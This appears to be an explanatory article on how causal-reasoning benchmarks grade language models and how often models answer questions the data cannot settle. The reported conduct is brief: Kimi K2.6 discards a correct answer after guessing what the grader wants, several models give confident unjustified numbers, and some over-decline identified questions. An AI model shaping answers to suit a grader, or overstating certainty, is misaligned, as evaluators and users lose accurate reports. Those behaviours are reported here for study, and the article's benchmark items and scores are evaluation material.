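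When the key is a published estimate, the auditor should compare the grader's tolerance with the study's own uncertainty. Acharya and colleagues count an effect as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value, which for the education question means 0.125 to 0.139. But the study's standard error of 0.049 implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.036 to 0.228, which is roughly 15 times as wide. The grader would reject 0.12, although Card's data are too imprecise to separate it from the reference value of 0.132. To be marked correct, a model has to reproduce the original analysis closely, including its choice of control variables.

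*CausalReasoningBenchmark*, which also uses real studies, has an optional setting that is too lenient in a different way. To allow for mix-ups such as percentages for proportions, the grader can multiply an answer by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100 and keep whichever version is closest to the answer key. This gives credit to a model that writes 5 for 0.05, but also to one whose answer is wrong by a factor of ten.

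### What the grader accepts, and what blanks earn

CLadder accepts yes or no, CausalProfiler a number, and CauSciBench a method and a number. CausalReasoningBenchmark requires one of five research designs, none of which is "no valid design", followed by an estimate and a standard error. None of the four gives credit for saying that the data can't settle the question.

Submitting a file of blanks to the grader will show how it scores them. Blanks usually get no credit, but some graders leave them out of the average, which can make a method that often fails look better than it is. In one of Panayiotou and colleagues' experiments, a method called VACA failed on 53.4% of runs because of numerical problems, yet its mean squared error was the second lowest of four methods. Its largest error was 2.4, while the other methods' largest errors ranged from 9.6 to 34, so the failures may have removed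 the hardest cases from its average. The published table lists the failure rate beside the error, so readers can take it into account, but a leaderboard that showed only the error would mislead them.

UniCo lets a model say that an effect is unidentified in only one of its 18 question types, which gives a causal graph and asks whether observational data can determine an effect. This type makes up 300 of the 13,321 test questions. GPT-5.4-mini got 36% right on a sample of 100, worse than the 50% or so expected from guessing yes or no. Training on UniCo's examples raised a small open model, Qwen3-4B, from 42.4% to 83.7%. But UniCo's numerical questions are all built to have answers, so they don't test whether a model can recognize, without being prompted, that a number isn't available.

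A benchmark that asks only "is this identifiable?" could overestimate how often a model would decline to give a number, because a model can detect a problem and answer anyway. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases in which a model judges a causal claim instead of computing a number. In one, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder. A refusal to endorse the claim earns credit only if the model names the flaw and says what information would settle the matter, such as a comparison of equally skilled players. "More research is needed" isn't enough. On 1,000 cases, five older models detected the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they detected it and still gave the wrong final judgment.

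Geng and colleagues also check whether models wrongly reject valid claims. In a test with 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. It would have looked excellent on a benchmark with only invalid claims. For counterfactual questions, they add a third answer, "conditional", to "valid" and "invalid". For example, "conditional" is the right answer to whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, because that depends on teammates, coaching and injuries that the case doesn't specify.

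These labels rest on human judgment. Language models checked them, and a solver also checked the harder cases. In the final review, agreement with the labels was 94%, so an auditor should expect to dispute some of them.

### Scoring identification apart from estimation

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* scores a model's research design separately from its estimate, because a wrong estimate can come from a bad design or a bug in the code, and a bad design can produce a right estimate by luck. It has 174 questions about 139 data sets, taken from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, the model specifies the research design, the treatment, the outcome, the control variables, the exact quantity to estimate, and details such as the instrument. The grader compares each entry with a reference specification.

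Besides instruments, adjustment and randomized trials, two other designs are common in the benchmark. *Difference-in-differences* compares how outcomes change over time in a treated group and an untreated group. *Regression discontinuity* compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won and narrowly lost. The baseline model, GPT-5.3 with reasoning and a Python environment, got these results:

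| Design in the reference answer | Questions | Median error of estimate | Right design | Fully correct specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 9.7% | 94.0% | 59.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 21.0% | 95.5% | 11.4% |
| Adjustment for recorded variables | 40 | 4.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Instrumental variable | 22 | 50.1% | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Randomized trial | 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
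| All | 174 | 13.5% | 81.0% | 37.9% |

The model would look much better if only its estimates were scored. Of these, 145 (83.3%) were inside the reference study's 95% confidence interval, but only 66 specifications were fully correct. At least 79 answers therefore had an acceptable estimate but a specification that failed some check. Apart from the single randomized trial, the model's estimates were closest on the adjustment questions, where it chose the right design least often.

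A few repeated mistakes account for much of the gap between 81.0% and 37.9%. On 28 regression discontinuity questions, the model labeled the effect at the cutoff a "local" average treatment effect, while the reference answer labeled it a "conditional" one, which is partly a difference in terminology. Accepting all 28 answers would raise the fully correct share to at most 54%, still far below 81%. The 81.0% also depends heavily on one mistake. Of the 33 wrong designs, 24 came from questions about a single study of home visits to infants, which the model misclassified as a randomized trial. Without that mistake, it would have chosen the right design about 95% of the time.

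Other errors are harder to excuse. The model left out necessary control variables on 42 questions. In a study of how sisters affect men's views on gender roles, the researchers used the sex of the next-younger sibling, which is close to random, as an instrument for the share of siblings who are sisters. The model did not use this instrument and adjusted for recorded variables instead.

*CauSciBench* also scores the choice of method and variables separately from the estimate, and reports a similar result. GPT-5-mini averaged 54 out of 100 for choosing the method on real studies, and 82 on both textbook and simulated problems. Models often fell back on ordinary regression.

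Separate scoring shows whether a model's reasoning supports its number, but it doesn't give the model a way to decline. Both benchmarks also compare answers with one reference analysis, though several designs may be defensible.

### Why so few questions are unidentified

The last step is to count the unidentified questions, which shows how much the fault can inflate a score. Guessing on them can add at most their share of the benchmark times the chance of guessing right. If 4% of CLadder's questions were unidentified and half of the guesses were right, guessing would add 2 percentage points to the score.

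In benchmarks built from real studies, the count is likely to be close to zero. Leban and colleagues found that 99.6% of the cases in their real-study sources were identifiable. This is weak evidence of how often real questions have answers, because researchers tend to drop questions that their data can't answer, and journals prefer papers with a definite finding. Benchmark authors then select again from the published studies. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* draws on three large reviews of such studies and includes only cases with a "clear and defensible identification strategy" and enough documentation to reconstruct the analysis.

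This selection can produce a very lopsided sample. Suppose researchers consider 1,000 questions, half of them identified. If they publish one in two of the identified questions and one in 500 of the others, the journals will contain 250 identified questions and one unidentified one. Identified questions then make up 99.6% of the published questions. These rates are invented, but they show how little we can learn from a published collection about the questions people start with. Even the identified questions are identified only under their studies' assumptions, which may be wrong.

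If 99.6% of questions were identified, a benchmark of 174 would contain about 0.7 unidentified ones. A model that never declines to answer would lose almost nothing, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish it from a model that declines when it should. Users haven't filtered their questions in this way. A company that asks whether its advertising raised sales may have data that can't settle the question, and it won't know that in advance. A benchmark meant to test whether models decline when they should has to include unidentified questions on purpose.

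### Six benchmarks compared

| Benchmark | Identified from what is told? | Source of key | Can answer "not identifiable"? | Credit for declining | Identification scored apart? | Unidentified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | Yes, by design | Simulation | No | None | No | Near zero by design; 2 of 50 in a disputed check |
| CausalProfiler | Only if the user ensures it | Simulation | No | None; failures listed separately | No | Not marked |
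| *CauSciBench* | Often needs unstated assumptions | Published studies, textbooks, simulation | No | None | Yes | Not marked |
| *CausalReasoningBenchmark* | Often needs unstated assumptions | Reference analyses | No | None | Yes | Near zero by selection |
| UniCo | Yes, for numerical questions | Exact calculation | Only when asked about identifiability | Only on those questions | As a separate question type | Zero for numerical questions |
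| CausalT5k | Often not, on purpose | Human judgment with checks | Yes, by refusing or "conditional" | Yes, if the reason is specific | No estimates to score | Substantial, by design |

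## What models do when no number is justified

Of the six benchmarks compared above, only CausalT5k gives credit for declining across its questions, and it never asks for a number. *CausalDS*, the source of the irrigation example, asks for numbers and gives credit for declining when the data can't settle the question. Its results show how often current models give a number anyway.

### How CausalDS works

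Every task starts from a causal model that the test-taker never sees. A program generates a causal graph, and a language model names the variables to fit a realistic setting, such as farming. The language model then checks every pair of variables that the graph leaves unconnected, because poorly chosen names could suggest a link that isn't there. It writes a short story that states each direct cause, and a further check compares the story with the graph. The program also adds equations to the graph and uses them to simulate a table of data, leaving out the hidden variables.

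Leban and colleagues make many of the tables harder to use by replacing a variable with several noisy measurements of it and giving the true value in only a small share of the rows. The noise makes an effect harder to estimate but does not affect whether the answer key classifies the effect as identified.

There are two exams. The realistic exam has 100 tasks, in a mix based partly on published studies. The hard exam has 200, with noisier measurements and more questions about causal effects. The researchers deliberately put 16 unidentified questions on the realistic exam and 56 on the hard exam.

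Twelve models took each exam three times. Five were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model ran as an agent that could use Python but not the internet. Prompts for average treatment effects include an instruction to return "null" if the effect isn't identifiable, so declining is explicitly allowed. For unidentified targets, the answer key counts only an abstention as correct, not bounds, and some of its verdicts are open to dispute.

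On the realistic exam, 17 tasks asked the models to reconstruct the causal graph from the story alone, and they did so perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts. Three of the six failures were safety refusals by one model's provider. So when a model answers a question it should decline, it has probably not misread which variable causes which.

### How often models decline

The table shows three rates for each exam. *Content* is the share of correct answers on identified questions with a discrete answer, such as yes or no. *Missed abstention* means answering when the target is unidentified, and *false abstention* means declining when it is identified.

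| Model | Realistic: content | Missed | False | Hard: content | Missed | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.8% | 5.7% | 63.5% | 10.5% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 38.8% | 2.0% | 87.7% | 48.3% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100.0% | 39.6% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 30.8% | 12.4% |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 98.0% | 41.1% | 10.9% | 85.7% | 19.8% | 16.8% |
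| Kimi K2.6 | 98.0% | 41.7% | 3.7% | 85.0% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.5% | 47.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.0% | 48.0% | 3.9% | 85.1% | 8.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 89.8% | 52.9% | 5.9% | 76.6% | 34.3% | 18.8% |
| GLM 5.3 | 96.4% | 54.2% | 0.0% | 81.8% | 21.7% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.3% | 63.6% | 2.0% | 86.1% | 47.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.5% | 65.2% | 5.7% | 69.5% | 44.6% | 20.2% |

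On the realistic exam, most models answered nearly all the identified content correctly but failed to decline about half of the unidentified questions. GLM 5.3 got 96.4% of the identified content right but failed to decline 54.2% of the unidentified questions. Claude Fable 5.1 failed to decline 47.9%, and its content score would probably have been higher without safety refusals, which count as failures. GPT-6 Astra was the exception, failing to decline in only two of its 48 attempts at unidentified questions.

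Sixteen questions is a small sample, even with three attempts at each. A rate near 50% could easily be off by 20 percentage points, so the order of the models in the middle of the table means little. The gap between Astra and most of the others is too large for sampling error to explain.

Most models missed fewer abstentions on the hard exam than on the realistic one, perhaps partly because of the mix of questions. Models are unusually likely to answer an unidentified question with a number when it is built around an instrumental variable. Such questions make up 14 of the 16 unidentified questions on the realistic exam, but only 22 of the 56 on the hard exam.

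However, false abstention grew. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5's false abstention rate was 16.8% and its missed abstention rate was 10.5%. The denominator for both rates is the number of unidentified questions plus the identified ones that the model declined, so 16.8% corresponds to about 11 of the 144 identified questions, or 8%.

Across both exams, the twelve models gave an unwarranted answer in 796 of 2,592 attempts at unidentified questions, or 31%. They wrongly declined in 261 of the other 8,208 attempts, or 3%. The 3% is a slight underestimate because some of those tasks offered no way to decline, but unwarranted answers were clearly the more common fault.

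### Asking about identification and asking for a number

In some tasks, the model must say whether an effect is identifiable, or by what method, and in others it must give the effect itself. If the effect is unidentified, both kinds of task require the same judgment, but several models did much better on one kind than on the other. The table shows how often seven of the models correctly declined.

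| Model | Realistic: asked about identification | Realistic: asked for the effect | Hard: asked about identification | Hard: asked for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 9 | 21 of 24 | 34 of 66 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 of 15 | 1 of 9 | 19 of 24 | 24 of 66 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 9 of 15 | 1 of 9 | 19 of 24 | 26 of 66 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 15 | 7 of 9 | 20 of 24 | 61 of 66 |
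| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 6 of 15 | 8 of 9 | 18 of 24 | 52 of 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 9 | 23 of 24 | 61 of 66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 of 15 | 9 of 9 | 24 of 24 | 66 of 66 |

On the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each declined correctly 86.7% of the time when asked about identification, but only 11.1% of the time when asked for the effect. Gemini's second figure drops to 8.3% if the score also penalizes wrongly declining an identified question. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better when asked for the effect, declining correctly 77.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% when asked about identification. K2-MoVA also did better when asked for the effect.

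These percentages come from very few questions. The realistic exam has five unidentified questions about identification and three about the size of an effect, and each model attempted them three times. If a model answered one effect question differently in all three runs, its rate would move by 33 points.

The hard exam has eight such questions of one kind and 22 of the other. Opus, Gemini and Qwen again declined far less often on this exam when asked for a number. DeepSeek and K2-MoVA declined about equally often on both kinds, so their reversal on the realistic exam may be mostly chance.

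Part of that remaining gap comes from the choice of stories. Nearly every model does well on stories in which a hidden common cause leaves traces in two recorded variables. These stories account for four of the eight identification questions on the hard exam, but only five of the 22 effect questions. Opus and Gemini each made only one mistake on them. Without these stories, Opus still declined on at least 75% of the identification questions and at most 39% of the effect questions. For Gemini, the figures are at least 58% and at most 20%.

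The comparison has two other weaknesses. The two kinds of question use different stories, so no model was asked both about the same story. Also, only the identification prompt tells the model not to assume that relationships are linear or that a treatment affects everyone equally. A model might treat such an assumption as allowed when asked for an estimate. That would explain some of the numbers, though it wouldn't justify giving them without stating the assumption.

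Even so, the results for Opus, Gemini and Qwen fit the pattern in CausalT5k, where a model can be good at judging identification and still give a number when none is justified.

### Why instruments tempt models

In the irrigation story, the subsidy is the instrument and subsoil permeability is the hidden confounder. A field gets irrigated only if the subsidy is large enough and the subsoil is permeable.

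As a hypothetical example of using the instrument, suppose officials award an adequate subsidy at random, and 40% of fields with the subsidy get irrigated, compared with none of the others. Average erosion is 3.4 tons per hectare with the subsidy and 3.0 without it. The subsidy affects erosion only through irrigation, so the difference of 0.4 tons per hectare must come from the 40% of fields that were irrigated because of the subsidy. For those fields, irrigation adds an average of 0.4 / 0.4 = 1 ton per hectare.

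That calculation is correct, but the question is about all fields. The other 60% have impermeable subsoil and are never irrigated, so the data don't show what irrigation would do to them. If it would add n tons there, the average effect over all fields is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × n. This is 0.4 tons if n is 0, 1 ton if n is 1, and 1.6 tons if n is 2. Anyone who answers 1 ton is assuming that irrigation has the same effect on both kinds of soil.

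With a hidden common cause and no instrument, a model can calculate only the raw gap. An instrument lets it use a well-known method to produce a respectable number, but for a slightly different question. On the hard exam, the twelve models correctly declined on an average of 65% of attempts at the instrument stories, compared with 92% for the stories in which a hidden cause leaves traces in two recorded variables. Of the 796 unwarranted answers on both exams, 502 came from stories built around an instrument and another 243 from larger stories that include something like one.

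Leban and colleagues examined how the models reasoned about the irrigation story. The task was to list the variables that an analyst must not adjust for. A model could also give the correct answer, that the effect isn't identifiable, or answer that no adjustment works but the effect is identifiable in some other way. Seven models said in all three runs that it was identifiable in some other way.

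They arrived at it differently. Gemma 4 26B asserted without question that the instrument identifies the effect. Qwen 3.6 35B reversed its position four times, then confirmed that the subsidy meets the three standard conditions for an instrument and stopped there. Those conditions hold, but they don't make the average over all fields identifiable. Claude Opus 4.8 saw the difficulty and assumed that the relationships were linear, although the story includes no such assumption and the task came with no data to check it against.

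Kimi K2.6 worked out the correct answer, including the difference between the effect on some fields and the effect on all of them. It then chose the wrong answer because it guessed that the question came from a course that expected the simpler one, adding that "the problem might not be that nuanced". Gemini 3.1 Pro first called the subsidy a valid instrument, then stated that an instrument may give only bounds, pointed out that the rule about permeable subsoil contradicts a linear model, and corrected its answer.

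In another story, the task was to estimate the effect with a 95% interval, using fossil reserves as the instrument. Opus wrote that an instrument alone doesn't identify the average effect in the population, then computed an estimate anyway. The instrument explained only 0.6% of the variation in the treatment, so the estimate would have been fragile even for an effect the instrument could identify.

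On the hard exam, the median unwarranted answer used 116,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), compared with 26,000 for a correct abstention. Many of the models that gave unwarranted answers ran a full analysis, even though the quantity could not be determined.

### Declining when the data are sufficient

False abstentions mostly come from a different kind of story. Suppose a hidden trait affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, as in world B of the hospital example, but here the drug works only by normalizing blood pressure. The hospital records blood pressure, and the trait affects it only through the drug. The *front-door* method then identifies the drug's effect on recovery.

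Suppose 70% of people who take the drug have normal blood pressure, compared with 20% of people who don't. Nothing confounds this comparison, so the drug normalizes blood pressure for an additional 50% of people. Among people with the same treatment, those with normal blood pressure have a recovery rate 40 percentage points higher. The trait can't explain that gap, because it is unrelated to blood pressure once treatment is held fixed. We can therefore calculate, without measuring the trait, that the drug raises the recovery rate by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

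Models often notice the hidden common cause, conclude that the effect can't be identified, and stop there. In one front-door story, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.5 and K2-MoVA declined to give a number in all three runs, although the quantity was identified. Six models, including Gemma 4 26B, gave a number every time. But Gemma also answers so many unidentified questions that its answers here are little evidence that it recognized the front-door structure.

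GPT-5.5 has the opposite bias. False abstentions make up 41% of its reasoning errors, compared with 19% across all twelve models. Its good record on unidentified questions may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to decline. Astra rarely made either mistake, so its record is more convincing.

Models can also confuse a noisy measurement with an unidentified effect. Leban and colleagues gave Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 35B ten tasks with identified answers, each at three levels of measurement noise. Kimi estimated the answers to two front-door questions with no noise or moderate noise. At the highest level, it began to build an estimate and then declined, arguing that the effect was unidentified. The added noise made the answer less precise, but the causal graph had not changed, so the effect was still identified. With only one attempt per version, the test cannot measure how common this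 mistake is.

### When the story matters more than the data

Whether a model declines to answer should depend on the causal structure of the problem, not on the story's topic, such as wildfires or wages. Leban and colleagues tested this by writing four stories for each of ten problems, keeping the graph and the numbers the same. Kimi and Qwen attempted each version once.

Most answers didn't change, with two exceptions. On a front-door problem, both models wrongly declined for the same two stories and attempted an estimate for the other two. On an unidentified problem, Qwen correctly declined for three stories but called the effect identifiable in the fourth. In that story, a rain gauge and a satellite each gave an imperfect measurement of true rainfall, the hidden cause. Qwen treated the two measurements as a substitute for the hidden cause. Some methods do this, but they need further assumptions,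 which Qwen neither stated nor checked.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, found a cruder version of this in older models. They simulated data on a drink and its health effects, then changed only the brand name. Whatever the data showed, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded that the drink was beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar". Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four combinations of name and true effect, so it was right in two.

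The example accompanies CausalPitfalls, a 2025 benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It has 75 questions on 15 common mistakes in causal analysis, and Du and colleagues used it to test ten models. Each type of question comes in five versions with progressively fewer hints. For one type, the easiest version names the confounder and tells the model to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome. GPT-4o grades the answers against a rubric, and three statisticians graded 150 of them as a check.

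CausalPitfalls mostly measures whether a model analyzes data properly, not whether it declines when no analysis would be enough. In another example, the benchmark asked models whether real data on Dutch research grants showed bias against women. All the models tested either blamed the difference in success rates on gender or invoked Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data reverses within each subgroup. A careful analysis supports neither claim, since the differences within disciplines could be due to chance. The right response was to report no clear evidence of bias, a conclusion about sampling error that more data could change.

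Du and colleagues found that letting models write and run code improved their results in every category. In CausalDS, every model could run code, but most still gave numbers for effects that no code could determine.

### Reasoning training and missing premises

Arithmetic problems can also lack a determinate answer, such as finding the weight of one parcel when two were only weighed together. If a model gives a weight anyway, a lack of specialist knowledge is a much less plausible explanation than it is for the irrigation question.

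AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025), the best-known broad test of whether models decline to answer, combines 20 datasets. Ravikumar (2026) reports in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that, on this benchmark, training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. They got worse even in domains on which they had been trained. According to Ravikumar, the models used the extra reasoning to invent the context that a question lacked.

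The 24% is an average over only two pairs of models, one in each pair with reasoning training and one without, all from 2025 or earlier. The CausalDS results from 2026 suggest that the problem isn't inherent in reasoning. Eleven of the twelve models ran with reasoning turned on, including Astra, which almost never failed to abstain when it should have. Gemma 4 26B, the only one that ran without it, had the highest rate of missed abstention on the realistic exam. But Gemma is also one of the smaller models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much reasoning would have helped it.

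The kind of training may matter more than the amount of reasoning. Ravikumar describes a 2026 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which a model gets a request that needs a software tool, but no suitable tool is available and the model should say so. Training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, made models more likely to invent a tool, even though the training involved no tools. Ravikumar attributes this to the training rewarding models for always producing a number, a habit that then spread. This is plausible, because every GSM8K problem has a numerical answer and a refusal earns nothing. But the experiment measured invented tools, not invented numbers, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

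Leban and colleagues describe CauGym (2026), a newer benchmark, as a set of probability problems, generated from random causal graphs, that sometimes leave out information needed for the answer. When they do, the grader accepts only the exact phrase "LACK_CONDITION". This makes grading simple, but a model that explained the gap in its own words could be marked wrong.

### Not knowing and not declining

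A model may give an unwarranted number because it believes the effect is identified, or because it has doubts but answers anyway. The evidence suggests that both happen, in proportions that vary by model.

Some models often fail to recognize that the data cannot settle a question. When asked directly about identification on the realistic exam, Gemma 4 26B correctly declined in only 2 of 15 attempts, and Kimi K3 in 3 of 15. Leban and colleagues also read the records of failed attempts by eight leading models. In 80% of the reasoning errors on the realistic exam, the model's first stated plan already contained the mistake, so there was usually no sign that the model had found the right answer and then abandoned it. Written reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reaches an answer, but this evidence suggests that most of these errors began as errors of judgment.

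Repeated runs complicate that conclusion. Qwen 3.6 35B declined at least once on all five unidentified questions about identification, but in all three runs on only one of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash declined at least once on four of the five, but never in all three runs. Given the same story and prompt, these models sometimes reach the right judgment and sometimes don't, so a single run would make them look better or worse informed than they are.

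Opus and Gemini are the strongest examples of models that can judge whether a number is justified but don't apply that judgment when asked for one. Even for them, "willingness" may be too simple a description, because Opus often made up for the missing data by assuming linearity or uniform effects, much as human researchers do. Some of its responses would have been defensible if it had stated the assumption alongside the number and the exam had allowed conditional answers.

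This distinction affects what a benchmark's scoring rule can achieve. Kimi K2.6 reached the right answer to the irrigation question but dropped it because of a guess about the grader, so clearer instructions might have been enough to prevent the error. Gemma took the instrument to settle the matter, so it treated its answer as correct. Telling it that wrong numbers lose points would give it no reason to decline.

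## Writing questions that provably have no determinate answer

Marking a number wrong and an abstention correct is fair only if nobody could have worked out the number. A question's author can prove this with the auditor's test from earlier, by constructing two worlds, like A and B, that fit the same data and everything the question says but have different answers. One such pair is enough to prove that the target is unidentified, because it rules out every method of analysis, including ones not yet invented.

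Proving that a target is identified requires deriving it from the data using only stated assumptions. Failing to find a pair is not enough, because the author may have missed one.

A certificate must also be consistent with every sentence of the question. In the front-door story, a hidden trait affects both who takes a drug and who recovers, and the drug works by normalizing blood pressure. Worlds A and B don't fit this story, because a coin flip assigns treatment in world A and the treatment does nothing in world B. Worlds C and D below fit it. In both, half the patients take the drug, and the chance of recovery is the sum of one part due to normal blood pressure and one due to the trait.

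| | World C | World D |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blood pressure, treated and untreated | 70% and 20% | 70% and 20% |
| Trait, treated and untreated | 84% and 64% | 70% and 45% |
| Normal blood pressure adds | 40 points | 20 points |
| Trait adds | 50 points | 80 points |
| Recovery, treated | 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.70 |
| Recovery, untreated | 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
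| Average treatment effect | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |

Nobody can tell these worlds apart if the hospital records only treatment and recovery. Recording blood pressure as well makes it possible to tell them apart, because 82% of treated patients with normal blood pressure recover in world C, compared with 76% in world D.

The two values should differ by more than twice the grader's tolerance, or one guess could pass in both worlds. Worlds C and D would work with a tolerance of 0.02 but not 0.05, because an answer of 0.15 is within 0.05 of both effects.

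### Procedures for settling the label

Inventing pairs by hand is slow, but for many questions a program can replace this work. For causal graphs, the standard tool is the identification algorithm of Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl. It takes a graph and a target and returns either a formula or a failure. It is complete, meaning that when it fails, no formula exists under the graph's assumptions alone. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, note that such procedures also show which part of the graph causes a failure.

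In the front-door story, the algorithm first groups variables that share a hidden cause. If the hospital records blood pressure, the drug and recovery form one group and blood pressure forms another. The probability of any patient's record then splits into one factor per group. To predict what happens if everyone takes the drug, the algorithm must remove the equation that determines who takes it. It can do this by averaging over who took the drug, because the drug has no further effect on recovery once blood pressure is fixed.

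In world C, this average gives a recovery rate of 77% with normal blood pressure and 37% without. If everyone took the drug, 65% would recover (0.7 × 0.77 + 0.3 × 0.37). If no one did, 45% would (0.2 × 0.77 + 0.8 × 0.37). The difference is the true effect, 0.20.

Without the blood pressure column, the only group left contains both drug and recovery, and the drug affects recovery directly. Averaging over who took the drug would now remove that effect. No other step applies, so the algorithm reports failure.

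Linear systems have a simpler test, known as a rank condition. In the three-parcel example, X and Y together weigh 10 kilograms, and Y and Z together weigh 7. The coefficients of these weighings form the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A target is identified exactly when its own row is a combination of the measured rows. The row for X − Z is (1, 0, −1), which is the first row minus the second, so X − Z is identified. X alone is not identified, because its row, (1, 0, 0), is not a combination of the two. A certificate comes from a change that the scale can't detect, such as adding 1 to X, subtracting 1 from Y and adding 1 to Z. Weights of 6, 4 and 3 give the same totals as 7, 3 and 4.

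Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, prove this condition for unknowns that take finitely many values, and count how often each case arises. Suppose there are three hidden switches, and each clue reveals whether an odd or even number of switches in some subset are on. There are seven possible questions of this form. Two independent clues settle three of them and leave four open, so a benchmark author can write both answerable and unanswerable questions from the same clues.

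The rank test assumes that nothing else restricts the unknowns, which is often false in word problems. If adult tickets cost $5, child tickets cost $3 and a family paid $8, it bought one of each. The test would classify both numbers as unidentified, because the equation alone doesn't require whole numbers of tickets.

Another option is to compute the lower and upper bounds on the answer and check whether they are equal. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (Bellot, 2026) shows how a computer can do this for variables with a few possible values. People in the hospital table fall into eight types, according to whether they took the treatment, would recover with it, and would recover without it. The four shares in the table give four equations for the unknown shares of the eight types. A linear program, which finds the smallest and largest values of a sum under such constraints,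 then gives 0.35 and 0.85 as the lowest and highest possible recovery rates if everyone took the treatment.

The solution at each end is a complete model, so the author gets a certificate pair along with the bounds. Adding constraints also lets this method include assumptions that a graph can't express. Bellot's job training example assumes that training never causes anyone to be unemployed. Under that assumption, if everyone were trained, the employment rate would be between 0.557 and 0.857. The gap of 0.30 is the share of people who were neither trained nor employed, since the data don't show whether training would have helped them.

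Bellot also gives a test for when a single linear program is enough, covering graphs in which no group of variables has more than two hidden causes. Other cases need harder optimization, which often becomes impractical as the number of variables grows.

### One instrument, three sets of assumptions

Whether a question has a determinate answer depends on both the data and the assumptions. Suppose a school district awards tutoring vouchers by lottery, a voucher affects test scores only by getting a pupil tutored, and scores run from 0 to 100.

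| | Tutored | Not tutored | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a voucher | 60% of pupils, averaging 70 | 40%, averaging 30 | 54 |
| Didn't win | 20%, averaging 80 | 80%, averaging 40 | 48 |

The voucher is an instrument, but if the question says nothing more, the average effect of tutoring over all pupils is unidentified. The lottery makes winners representative of all pupils. Tutored winners contribute 0.6 × 70 = 42 points to the winners' average, and the other 40% could have contributed anything from 0 to 40 if they had been tutored. Universal tutoring would therefore give an average between 42 and 82. The same reasoning for pupils who didn't win gives an average between 32 and 52 with no tutoring. The effect could be anywhere from 42 − 52 = −10 to 82 − 32 = 50.

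Suppose the question adds that tutoring raises every pupil's score by the same amount. Winners score 6 points higher on average and are 40 percentage points more likely to get tutoring, so the effect is 6 / 0.40 = 15 points for everyone.

If the question instead adds only *monotonicity*, here meaning that winning a voucher never stops a pupil from getting tutored, then 20% of pupils get tutored whether or not they win, 40% never do, and 40% do only if they win. The 6-point gap comes entirely from the last group, so tutoring adds an average of 15 points for them. The effects on the other two groups remain unknown.

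| What the question grants | Average effect over all pupils | Average effect on pupils tutored only if they win |
|---|---|---|
| Valid instrument only | −10 to 50 | unidentified |
| Also monotonicity | −10 to 50 | 15 |
| Also an equal effect on every pupil, instead of monotonicity | 15 | 15 |

A model that answers "15, assuming tutoring helps every pupil equally" is therefore not inventing a number. But if the answer form accepts only a number, a grader can't tell this response from an unsupported "15", so the question writer must either say in the question whether tutoring helps every pupil equally or add a field for assumptions.

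### What the question has to state

To make the label defensible, a question should say:

- which quantity it asks for, and for which population;
- whether the story mentions every common cause, including hidden ones;
- which variables the data include;
- whether the test-taker may assume linearity, equal effects or monotonicity;
- whether outside knowledge counts;
- which responses the grader accepts, such as a number, bounds, a conditional answer or "not identifiable".

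In *CausalDS*, Leban and colleagues label an effect by running identification software on the causal graph. They give no credit for bounds or for sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong hidden confounding would have to be to change a conclusion. They acknowledge that abstention scores therefore test "whether the agent adopts the benchmark's identification standard", and that other analyses may be defensible.

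This policy is reasonable if test-takers know about it. But only the prompts that ask about identification rule out linearity and equal effects. Adding the same sentence to the prompts that ask for an effect size would remove most of the dispute.

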